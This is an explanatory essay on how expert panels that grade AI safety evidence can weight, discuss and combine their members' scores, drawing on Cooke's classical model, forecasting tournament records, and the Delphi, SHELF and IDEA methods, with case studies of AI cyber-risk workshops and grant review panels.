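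Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have performed equally well and deserve equal weight, so the combined probability is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one and the combined probability of heads rises to 0.68. The analyst then tests that figure on the missing tail. Leaving out a head shifts the probability towards tails in the same way, so the weighted combination looks worse than it is every time.

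Cooke instead split the test questions from 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every possible split, and Colson and Cooke review that work.

| Comparison | Questions used to set the weights | Weighting won in |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | all but one | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | every possible selection | 45 of 62 studies |
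| Colson and Cooke | 80 per cent | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80 per cent | 42 of 49 studies |

The last two rows overlap, and three of the five comparisons list Cooke as an author. Still, all five favour performance weights, and the coin example reasonably explains why Clemen's result was the weakest. It seems safe to conclude that performance weights usually help on questions that resemble the test questions.

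Clemen's point about honesty is harder to settle. The classical model rewards honest percentiles over a long series of questions, and Cooke concedes that rewarding individual answers is a different goal. He thinks it is the wrong goal, and illustrates this with two forecasters who give the same range of rain probabilities over 1,000 days. When the first says 5, 15 or 95 per cent, it rains on 5, 15 or 95 per cent of those days. When the second gives a probability below 50 per cent, it never rains, and when the probability is above 50 per cent, it always rains. A standard score that marks each day separately gives the second forecaster a better result (0.835 against 0.665), even though the second forecaster's probabilities are badly calibrated.

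Cooke treats that as a defect of the score, but somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella would much rather have the second forecaster. A safety panel that has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones might too. Its organisers should therefore decide whether they need experts who give good probabilities or experts who sort cases well before they choose how to score the experts' records.

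A record is also useless if the differences between experts are due to luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones, and the odds against luck producing such a difference were a million to one or longer. This suggests that some people are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of questions on one subject.

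### Test questions for AI safety evidence

Hanea and colleagues want test questions to represent the real ones, take the same form and require the same kind of thinking. The ideal source is an experiment whose results will come out shortly after the experts answer. Soares and colleagues describe a study that came close to this standard in another way. The experts had to project how often certain bacteria would resist certain antibiotics, and the ten test questions were about the same resistance rates in earlier periods.

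The nearest equivalent for an AI panel is probably an evaluation with unpublished results. A developer or a testing institute could describe the tasks, the model and the tools, and ask the panel what the model scored. The answers already exist, so the organisers could score the panel's estimates immediately, and ten such questions might fit into a morning. The organisers would have to check that no panel member had seen the results. They would also need a fair selection of results, because a developer that chose only its surprising ones would make good experts look bad.

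Predicting replications tests a skill closer to the panel's main job of deciding how far to believe a finding. Another team might repeat an uplift trial with new participants, or rerun a capability test with better tools, and the panel would predict the new result. An expert who can tell which test results will change when testers try harder has the skill needed for the item about drawing out a model's full ability. But replications are expensive, and few teams would run ten of them to grade a panel.

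Incidents after release come closest to the harm itself. The panel could estimate how many confirmed cases of one kind of misuse a named public database will list within six months. The count will come too late for the current decision, but it can be used to weight the experts' judgements next time. It is also a poor measure of how much misuse occurred, since victims may not report an attack or know that the attacker used a model.

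Hanea and colleagues advise analysts to write the test questions with specialists, who then cannot sit on the panel because they know the answers. In a field with few specialists, this could exclude some of the best candidates for the panel. If the evidence covers both biology and hacking, the panel needs test questions in both, because researchers know little about how well experts' skill in one subject carries over to a neighbouring one.

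#### Rare and severe harm

All these questions are about things that happen fairly often, but the panel's most important judgement may be about a disaster that has never happened. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance, and none occurs. That result had a 37 per cent chance if the first expert was right and a 90 per cent chance if the second was. Even after 100 questions, the panel would have only weak evidence about which expert's estimates were better, although they differed tenfold.

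Organisers therefore have to use more common events as a substitute and hope that the skill carries over. One large set of forecasts provides some evidence on whether it does.

### What the records of AI forecasters show

Superforecasters are people chosen for their outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. Colson and Cooke point out that choosing them amounted to giving 98 per cent of the original project's participants a weight of zero. Superforecasters are therefore a good test of whether a strong record in general forecasting helps with questions about AI.

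The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known. Four of those 38 were about AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
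|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the group with the better general record underestimated it more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A panel that had weighted its members by their tournament results would have underestimated AI progress even further.

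The errors continued in a later survey with different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports answers its expert panel gave between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33 per cent forecast for 2030. A comment on the article notes that this meant five of 15 problems, so one or two lucky solutions would change the figure a lot.

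Weighting cannot correct an error that everyone shares, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest answer. The experts and superforecasters in the programming survey did disagree, however. A quarter of the superforecasters expected 60 per cent or more by 2030, so weighting could have helped if an earlier record had identified the people with the higher forecasts. Superforecaster status would not have identified them, given the results from 2022.

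The organisers can't just raise every forecast to compensate, either. In the same tournament, both groups expected too much of climate technology, predicting that machines would capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the true figure was 0.01 million. A correction based on one field could therefore make forecasts worse in another.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same views about those risks, so weighting by accuracy would have changed the group's estimates very little. This doesn't prove that a good record is worthless for judging rare disasters, because nobody knows yet which long-term estimates are right.

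Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that continued the current trend. A safety panel could include a trend line in its test and score it alongside the experts. If no expert beats it on questions about capability, the panel has little reason to argue over which experts deserve more weight on those questions. Forecasting records on such questions will become easier to find. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes questions about near-term progress in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR.

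### Other grounds for weight

Seniority and the opinion of colleagues do not predict good judgement, as noted earlier, so they are poor substitutes when organisers have no test questions. Peer nomination also tends to favour people who know one another and who may make similar errors. Hanea and colleagues advise against basing weights on anything except earlier performance at similar tasks, citing studies that tried self-ratings, peer ratings and citation counts.

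One form of self-rated confidence works better because the expert's record limits its effect. In a version of the classical model, the analyst uses each expert's information score for each question instead of the average. An expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question then loses influence on that question only. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, this raised the typical advantage over equal weights from 3.36 to 3.86, measured on the same questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke did not test it on new questions. It also depends on experts noticing when they know too little about a question, and M plainly did not notice, giving narrow ranges that missed the answer five times in ten.

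Experts' knowledge of the particular item is a better reason to give them different amounts of influence, provided the organisers decide this before anyone scores. A virologist, for example, may have no useful opinion about how the testers configured a hacking agent. If the virologist can answer "cannot tell", they get zero weight on that item, and nobody has to judge their general ability. For finer distinctions, such as giving the virologist double weight on biology items, the organisers would need evidence they are unlikely to have.

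#### Conflicts of interest

Experts with a conflict of interest should be excluded, because test questions would not reveal their bias. Someone who owns shares in the developer has no reason to distort an estimate of last year's resistance rates or another company's test scores. That person could get an excellent calibration score and still lean towards approval when judging the developer's own model. A high weight would then increase the effect of the bias. The same applies to a competitor's employee, who would probably lean against approval.

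Averaging scores offers limited protection against bias. If two members of a five-person panel score an item one point too high because of their ties to the developer, the mean rises by 0.4. The developer's staff should therefore not score, but they can answer the panel's factual questions because they often know things about the tests that nobody else does.

Excluding everyone with a past grant or consulting job would leave few people who understand frontier models. The organisers can instead publish lesser ties like these and report the result with and without the experts who have them. Readers needn't worry about the ties if the result barely changes, but if the verdict changes, the panel needs more independent members.

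### When equal weights are the better default

Equal weights are usually the better choice for a panel that grades AI safety evidence today. No one has published a set of test questions for this work, and weights based on unsuitable questions can easily favour the wrong people. Even with good questions, a short test gives unstable results. Colson and Cooke show that removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

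Colson and Cooke also describe a study of surgical procedures, with eight experts and ten test questions, in which weighting the experts helped only on the questions used to set the weights. On those questions, the weighted combination scored 0.61 and equal weights scored 0.36. On new questions, the weighted combination scored less than half as much as equal weights. They accept that an analyst might reasonably choose equal weights in such a case. A panel can run the same check on its own data.

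Weighting also helps more when at least one expert on the panel is well calibrated. When the best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, the typical advantage of weighting on new questions was 1.54, and otherwise it was 1.14. In 12 of the 33 studies, the version that sets weights question by question gave one expert all the weight. Cooke says experts who lose their weight are not "rejected", because the others' answers already capture what they know. That may be true when experts give a range for a measured quantity, but a safety panel's report should still include the doubts of an expert whose weight is zero.

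Rubric scores raise a further difficulty for the classical model, which rates people on how well they state their uncertainty about quantities. That record is weak evidence of how carefully they read logs. Expert E on the invented panel gave the tests a 0 after finding in the logs that the testers had counted refusals as failures. If E had done badly on the classical model's test questions and received a twentieth of the weight, with the rest divided equally among the other four, the panel's score would have risen from 2.4 to 2.85 despite the same fault in the logs.

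The case for performance weights is stronger when the panel is estimating a quantity, has at least ten good test questions similar to the real ones, and finds that the weights outperform equal weights on questions not used to calculate them. Until then, a panel can report the equally weighted result as its main figure and still ask a few test questions. Hanea and colleagues note that without such questions it is nearly impossible to validate any way of combining the answers, including a plain average. If the same people serve on several panels, their answers will eventually form a record long enough to use.

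## How are the discussion and the second round run?

The averages and weights described so far apply to a panel's final scores. After giving their first scores, the experts have to learn what the others thought and why, and get a chance to change their minds. Methods for doing this differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and whether they have to agree.

### Four procedures

In a Delphi study, the experts never meet. Each one sends the facilitator a score and reasons. The facilitator sends back a summary of the group's scores, often the median and the range of the middle half, with the reasons but no names. The experts then score again, and the process may repeat several times. The final figure is usually the median or mean of the last round. A senior expert can't dominate, because the experts don't know who gave which answer. But even a simple question, such as Expert A asking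 which log Expert E was reading, takes a whole round, so the answer may arrive weeks later.

In the nominal group technique, experts meet in one room but begin by writing down their ideas silently and alone. Suppose the invented panel wants to list everything that could make a test understate a model's ability. After writing their lists, the experts take turns reading out one idea at a time until the facilitator has written them all down. The group then discusses the ideas to clarify them and merge duplicates. Finally, each expert privately ranks the three most important ideas, giving three points to the first, two to the second and one to the third, and the facilitator adds up the points. With five experts, an idea can get at most 15 points. The technique works better for producing a list than for judging one item in depth, so a panel might use it while writing its rubric.

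The Sheffield framework (SHELF) is used to estimate uncertain quantities. Each expert in a small workshop privately writes down a plausible range and then the values that divide it into equally likely parts. The facilitator shows everyone's answers to the group, which discusses them and settles on a single probability distribution. The experts must agree that it represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, even if their own beliefs differ.

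For example, three experts might estimate how many novices out of 100 would complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and give medians of 10, 15 and 40. After the discussion, they could agree that an observer would put the median at 20 and see a fair chance of 40 or more, even if the third expert still thinks 40 is about right.

IDEA starts the same way, but after the discussion the experts revise their estimates privately and a formula combines them. The same three experts might revise their medians to 12, 15 and 33, which average 20. This is the same figure as in the SHELF example, but nobody had to negotiate it, and the report can show the three answers behind it.

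| | Delphi | Nominal group | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees whose scores? | Everyone sees a summary of the group's | Everyone sees the ideas and the total votes | Everyone sees each first judgement | Everyone sees the first estimates |
| Are names attached? | No | To ideas, but not to votes | Usually | Usually not, though speakers may identify themselves |
| Do members talk? | No, they exchange written reasons | Yes, mainly to clarify ideas | Yes | Yes |
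| Must they agree? | No, though some studies set a target | No | Yes, on what an impartial observer would believe | No |
| Where does the final figure come from? | The median or mean of the last round | The sum of private votes or ranks | The distribution that the group settles on | A formula applied to the private second estimates |

The methods' names are a rough guide, because organisers mix the steps. Murray and colleagues followed the IDEA protocol and call their study a modified Delphi, although their experts talked to each other.

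The IDEA steps seem the best default for a panel that grades the safety evidence for one model, because someone can answer a question about the logs in a minute and dissenters keep their own scores. Delphi is better if the panel is too large to meet or if members would be afraid to contradict a senior colleague in person. SHELF makes sense when a decision-maker needs one distribution for a few important quantities and the experts can work on them for a day.

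### Choosing what to discuss

In a three-hour meeting, a panel with 60 items has three minutes for each, or 15 minutes each if the facilitator picks only 12. The items with the widest spread of scores are the obvious ones to pick, but the pattern of scores also matters, as these invented examples show.

| Item | Scores | Range | What the facilitator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | 4, 3, 3, 2, 0 | 4 | Discusses it, because one expert reports a fault that the others don't mention |
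| The tests covered the important tasks | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3 | Discusses it, because the panel has split into two camps |
| The testers attacked the safeguards thoroughly | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 1 | Skips it |
| Outsiders could check the results | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | Reads the reasons before skipping it |

On the second item, the mean of 2.8 would hide the split. Each expert may have marked the last item down for a different fault, even though it looks settled. If all five faults are real, the item probably deserves less than a 2, and nobody will find out unless the facilitator reads the reasons.

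Spread is harder to compare across questions when a panel estimates quantities as well as probabilities. Murray and colleagues found that their experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. They note that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed 1. A facilitator who ranked all the questions by spread might spend the whole meeting on quantities, so it would be better to rank the two kinds separately.

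### Running the discussion

The facilitator can open each item with a short written summary that gives the best reason for each position, at similar length, however many people hold it. For the first item in the table, the summary might read: "The case for a high score is that the testers used tools and several prompting methods. The case for a 0 is that they counted refusals as failures. The logs should show whether they did." Expert E can then explain the point in person or stay anonymous.

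Some Delphi studies ask people to justify their answers only if those answers fall outside the middle half of the group's. A busy expert might therefore move towards the middle to avoid writing another paragraph. Asking everyone for reasons removes that incentive.

Before anyone defends a score, the facilitator should ask a few experts to restate the item in their own words. If expert A thinks the item is about how hard the testers worked and expert E thinks it is about whether the results can be trusted, they have answered different questions. The facilitator then corrects the wording and asks everyone to score the item again. The record should list any changed scores as corrections, because the experts haven't changed their minds about the evidence.

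If the experts all understood the item in the same way, it helps to ask next what would change their scores. An expert who would change their score after seeing the logs disagrees about a fact, which the panel can look up. If an expert accepts everything in the logs and still wouldn't change their score, they are applying a different standard.

Suppose the invented panel opens the logs and finds that the model completed 40 of 100 tasks and that 30 of its 60 failures were refusals. The model could therefore be capable of completing anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent of these tasks. The experts then score the item again privately, using the fuller rubric, in which a 0 means that a fault makes the results uninformative and a 2 means that the testers tried at most one set of tools.

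| Expert | First score | Second score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | I had not seen the refusals. The model may have refused the most dangerous tasks, which matter most. |
| B | 3 | 0 | The true result could be almost twice the reported one. |
| C | 3 | 2 | D is right that there was only one set of tools. The 70 tasks that the model attempted still tell us something. |
| D | 2 | 2 | No change. I agree with C about the 70 tasks. |
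| E | 0 | 0 | No change. |

The mean falls from 2.4 to 0.8. Because each expert gave a reason, a reader can see that A and B responded to a fact in the logs. If A had written only "moved closer to the group", the facilitator should have asked whether anything in the discussion had persuaded A. The remaining disagreement is much clearer than before, and is about whether the attempted tasks are a fair sample. The developer could help settle it by running the refused tasks on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

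### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, announced in advance. The experts then know how much time they are committing, and the organisers can't keep going until they get an answer they like. IDEA has two rounds of estimates.

A panel can instead stop when its members agree closely enough, but then the last dissenters can end the exercise by giving in. A stability rule avoids this by stopping the panel when few members are still changing their scores, whether or not they agree. For example, the organisers might stop when fewer than one score in ten changes between rounds.

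Agreement and stability can come apart, as in these invented scores from five experts, listed in the same order each time.

| Item | Second round | Third round | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | Stop |
| 2 | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 | Stop and report both positions |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | Find out what changed, and perhaps hold another round |
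| 4 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | Find out what changed, and perhaps hold another round |

On item 2, the experts disagree but have stopped changing their scores, so another round would probably achieve little. On item 3, they agree closely in each round, but on a different score each time. Item 4 has a mean of 3 in both rounds, although four of the five experts changed their scores. A stability rule should therefore be based on individual changes rather than the average.

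Tired experts' scores can also look stable if they send back the same answers without rethinking them. Dropouts can make a panel appear to agree. If the two experts who gave the test coverage a 1 drop out, the remaining scores are 4, 4 and 4, though nobody has changed their mind. The facilitator should compare only the people who answered in both rounds, and report how many left.

### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

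A cyber-risk study published in December 2025 by SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, shows how much work IDEA can involve. Its human panel estimated how AI would change one type of crime and did not rate the safety evidence for any one model. Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, and the panel worked on one of them, in which attackers break into a small company through a public web application, steal its data and encrypt its files for ransom. The attackers rank in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states.

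The risk model multiplies four quantities to get the expected damage per year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The attack has several steps and the attackers must succeed at all of them, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The experts estimated each step's chance of success assuming that the previous step had worked.

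Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts had to say how each factor would change with more capable AI. The researchers represented levels of capability with tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, arranged from easy to hard. They typically asked what the value of a factor would be if a given task were the hardest that the AI could solve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper on the method, defines the hardest task an AI can solve as one it solves more than nine times in ten, while mostly failing at anything harder.

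Each expert had 50 estimates to make in each round, covering ten factors with five tasks each. Each estimate used IDEA's four-part question and came with a written reason. Two rounds with nine experts would produce 900 estimates, or 3,600 numbers. The researchers had already cut the workload by leaving out factors whose probability was at least 85 per cent without AI, since AI could not raise those much.

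The experts made their first estimates alone and in their own time. They then met in an online workshop to discuss one another's estimates and reasons, concentrating on where they disagreed. Superforecasters ran the workshop and questioned the experts about their reasoning. When discussing the number of attackers, for example, the group raised some limiting factors that AI could not relax. Afterwards, the experts made their second and final estimates, again alone.

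All this took weeks or months. The companion paper puts the commitment at up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model, which helps to explain why the panel covered only one of the nine. (Language models supplied the estimates for the others.)

#### What the workshop could and couldn't sort out

Murray and colleagues noticed that one expert had given the same estimate for all five tasks on one factor. The expert may have missed that each task stood for a more capable AI, or may have thought that AI made no difference to that factor beyond a certain point. The estimates would look the same either way, so only the expert's written reason or a direct question could show which it was.

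Small disagreements matter in a model like this because they multiply. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step a 0.6 chance of success while another gives each 0.7. The first expert's answers imply a 0.6⁵, or 0.08, chance that the attack succeeds, and the second's imply 0.7⁵, or 0.17. A facilitator who looked only for wide gaps on single questions would miss this twofold disagreement about the result. Before the discussion starts, showing each expert the overall probability that their own answers imply would reveal it.

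The final formula gave all nine experts equal weight. In each run of a computer simulation, the researchers picked one expert at random and drew every value in the model from that expert's ranges. Over many runs, this produces a linear pool of the experts' views of the total risk. Drawing all the values from one expert preserves the relationship between that expert's answers. If one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10 per cent success rate and another expects 300 with a 30 per cent success rate, they predict 10 and 90 successful attacks, an average of 50. Averaging each factor first would give 200 attacks with a 20 per cent success rate, or 40 successful attacks.

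The experts' combined distribution of total risk had a long upper tail. A minority of very high values raised its mean above the middle half of the simulated results. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

The findings on the human panel describe how far the experts differed and how wide their ranges were, but give no figure for how far the estimates moved after the workshop. This is a pity because the second round was a large part of the cost. A safety panel could publish the first- and second-round scores side by side, as in the table for Experts A to E, at almost no extra expense.

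### A Delphi study with 272 experts

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the results of a much larger exercise, in which 272 experts were asked about 24 risks from AI in general, from fraud to weapons, rather than about any particular model. According to the full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts answered online from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, they saw other people's comments, without names, and charts of the group's answers.

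The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. They also rated how vulnerable 14 industries and seven kinds of people or organisations were to each risk, and judged who was responsible for dealing with it. Nine experts working through one ransomware scenario could not have assessed nearly as many questions.

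With a large panel, researchers can also estimate how much the results depend on who happened to take part. The mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5). These intervals overlap so much that the order of the two risks means very little. But they don't account for bias shared by the whole panel, and the paper acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

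Anonymity probably helped some members speak freely. The panel included nine people from frontier AI companies and twelve from governments, who might have hesitated to blame their employers under their own names.

#### Questions that nobody could clear up

The experts in the Delphi study could not ask what a question meant. One of the 24 risks was the welfare of AI systems, but the scale described harm to people and institutions. Some experts seem to have rated harm to humans and others harm to AI. The researchers noticed the confusion in the experts' comments and left those ratings out of the main figures. In a meeting, someone would probably have raised the problem early.

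A similar difficulty affected the scenario in which governments and companies take "pragmatic" steps to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. Five risks stayed above a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in this scenario, but a reader can't be sure which measures the experts assumed.

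With so many comments, the experts also relied on AI-written summaries, and they could open the comments underneath. The paper reproduces one summary, about AI pursuing its own goals. Most of it covers the views of the worried experts, followed by the view of others that AI lacks true goals and a closing statement of the disagreement. If most of the comments expressed worry, the summary reflects the group fairly, but it is less helpful to someone who wants the best case on each side before scoring again.

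#### Agreement after three rounds

The study used a fixed number of rounds and a separate rule for deciding where the experts agreed. The researchers considered measuring stability instead, but thought readers would find it harder to interpret. Later rounds opened with each expert's earlier answers already filled in. This saved a lot of typing, but an expert who did nothing kept the same score, so unchanged answers would be weak evidence that experts had reconsidered and stood by them. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds.

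The experts agreed far more often at the top of the scale than in the middle. When the median rating for vulnerability was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81 per cent of the ratings met the test for consensus, compared with 14 per cent when it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The paper takes this to mean that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable but are less sure about the cases in between.

The rule itself may explain part of the difference. It required a minimum share of answers to equal the median. The paper gives that share as more than 60 per cent in one place and more than 50 per cent in another. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, more than half of the answers must be 5s, so the lower threshold is always met. It may not be met when the median is 3. For example, the answers 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 have a median of 3, but only one of the five is a 3.

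More rounds would probably not have resolved some of the remaining disagreement. The paper describes disputes about vulnerability as mostly factual, while those about responsibility, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only supplies computing power, depend largely on values. For disagreements that Delphi can't resolve, it suggests adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on the dispute. A safety panel with enough money could run a large anonymous round to find where experts disagree, then hold a small meeting with people from each side to discuss only those items.

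## Does discussion make scores more accurate, or only more alike?

Experts' scores usually move closer together after a discussion. Someone may have pointed out a fact the others missed, or the others may have given way to a confident colleague, and the new scores can look the same either way. To tell which happened, researchers need questions whose answers they can check, or a second panel that judges the same material separately.

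### Two groups judge the same tests

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on AI and cybercrime that split its experts into two panels only to keep the groups small. The experts estimated one risk, which concerned a single step in an attack on a large American company. They estimated it for imagined models and did not rate the safety evidence for a real one.

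In the scenario, criminals have already tricked an employee with a targeted email and now have to create malware and get it running. The experts received a baseline of 25 per cent, which was professional forecasters' estimate, from another study, of the criminals' chance of success without AI. They then estimated the chance of success with a model that could solve a given Cybench task but nothing harder. Cybench tasks are puzzles that involve breaking or analysing software to find a hidden string of text. The fastest human team's time on each task shows how hard it is. The researchers picked five of the 40 tasks, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

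The researchers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted. Two of these could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers later excluded two experts who had misread the question. The published table lists seven experts, but two have no answers after the second task. They are probably the two who left early, which would leave only five complete sets of answers.

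The two-hour workshop took place online. Experts from the same organisation went into different groups, and each group had members from the public and private sectors. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter an estimate, five minutes to look at one another's estimates and discuss them, and two and a half minutes to revise. Split equally among a group of four, the five minutes allowed each person 75 seconds to talk. The table gives all the estimates in per cent, with the experts in the same order each time.

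| Task and fastest human time | Group A, first | Group A, second | Group B, first | Group B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun, 7 minutes | 30, 28, 35, 27 | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25, 75, 25.5 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 |
| Network Tools, 42 minutes | 55, 40, 35, 42 | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 25.1, 30 | 27, 28, 28 |
| Unbreakable, 123 minutes | 40, 30, 50 | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail, 244 minutes | 55, 40, 60 | 60, 55, 60 | 35, 32 | 33, 33 |
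| Frog WAF, 330 minutes | 65, 70, 75 | 70, 70, 75 | 37, 38 | 38, 38 |

On the first task, Group A's estimates spanned eight points before the discussion and one point afterwards, while their average hardly moved. In Group B, one expert lowered their estimate from 75 to 30 but gave no written reason, so a reader can't tell whether the 75 came from a misunderstanding or was a real opinion they gave up under pressure.

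By the last task, Group A averaged about 72 per cent and Group B 38 per cent, but estimates within each group differed by no more than five points. A facilitator who had seen only one group would have reported near-agreement. The average of all five final answers was 58 per cent, 12 points from the nearest expert's estimate.

The groups had settled on opposite arguments. Group A thought that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems, so skill at isolated puzzles would add little. They also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the last task, one member of Group B wrote that after the discussion it seemed better to ask whether the puzzle represented a real network than whether it was hard.

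The evidence that discussion drove the groups apart is weak. The two members of Group B who stayed to the end had already given the two lowest estimates on the first task, before any discussion. Even if discussion had no effect, a random split of five experts into groups of three and two would put the two with the lowest estimates in the smaller group one time in ten. The "first" estimates on later tasks add little evidence, because the experts made them after discussing the earlier tasks. A cleaner design would collect first estimates for all five tasks before any discussion.

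Murray and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task. The experts had little time, and they made different assumptions about the victim's defences and about whether the model could solve a task once or reliably. Overall, the experts thought models of the time raised the criminals' chance from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. The second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed.

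More puzzles of the same kind would not settle that disagreement, as Murray and colleagues say themselves. They recommend uplift studies instead.

### What grant panels show

Committees that award research grants have dealt with this problem for much longer, and their reviewers agree poorly with one another. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists reliabilities for a single reviewer of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 in medical research. The first three figures are close to the 0.27 for one of the psychiatrists who rated AI answers, but one study that modelled the grant review process in more detail found 0.80.

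At the US National Institutes of Health, two or three reviewers assess a proposal before the meeting. The whole panel then discusses it, and the final score is the average of the scores from all members without a conflict of interest. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that the discussion changes whether a proposal is funded in only 10 to 13 per cent of cases. The assigned reviewers' scores are generally closer together after the discussion.

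Closer scores within a panel don't mean that a second panel would reach the same result. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European funding scheme, reports that in earlier research on larger panels, discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. In the European scheme, groups of about three reviewers agreed closely both before and after their meetings, so there was little disagreement for discussion to reduce. The reviewers may have agreed partly because most of the proposals were good.

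Discussion sometimes appears to change much more. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funding round in which only 13 of the top 25 proposals after the first phase were still in the top 25 after the second. Reviewers also seemed to agree more after the discussion. But the review attributes the changed ranking to the influence of patients and other stakeholders, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

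Discussion can make panel members agree more without making their average score more accurate. Suppose each member moves 80 per cent of the way towards the panel's average. The gaps between their scores shrink to a fifth of their original size, but the average doesn't change, so it is no more accurate. If a second panel does the same, the difference between the two panels' averages also stays the same. Any measure of inter-rater reliability would still improve between rounds, so a safety panel should calculate its reliability from the scores its members gave privately in the first round.

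None of the grant studies can show whether discussion makes scores more accurate, because nobody knows the right score for a grant proposal.

### Predictions that researchers could check

Replication studies do provide answers, so researchers can compare the results with what experts predicted before and after talking.

The main evidence that discussion helps comes from repliCATS, a project that uses the IDEA protocol to predict whether research claims will replicate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that participants were right on 21 of 25 claims. The 25 participants worked in five groups of five. They had about 15 minutes to study each claim and give a private probability, then about 15 minutes to discuss it, after which they revised their answers privately.

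Of the 625 individual judgements, 254 improved by an average of 13 percentage points, 121 got worse by an average of 11, and 250 stayed the same. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate overall. The average Brier score, where lower is better, fell by 0.03 (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.04). This gain was modest but worthwhile, given that individual participants' scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251 before the discussion.

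The Brier score can fall even when the group knows no more than before. The score uses squared errors, and the average squared error falls when people merely move closer together, as happened with the Zurich students.

The plain distance from the truth avoids this problem. When the outcome is yes or no, the average of the individual distances always equals the distance of the average probability, so people can't reduce it merely by moving together. Adding up the improvements and deteriorations gives

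(254 × 13 − 121 × 11) / 625 = 3.2

The groups' average probabilities therefore moved about three points towards the right answer. Convergence alone can't explain that.

Some of the gain could have come from thinking about the claims a second time, because the experiment compared the same people before and after discussion and had no comparison group that reconsidered the claims without discussing them. Some participants may also have known the answers already. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) describe the same experiment in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* and warn that the replication results were already public and that most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers. The facilitators asked anyone who was confident they knew an outcome to stay out of that discussion, but a participant who vaguely remembered the result could still have influenced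 the others.

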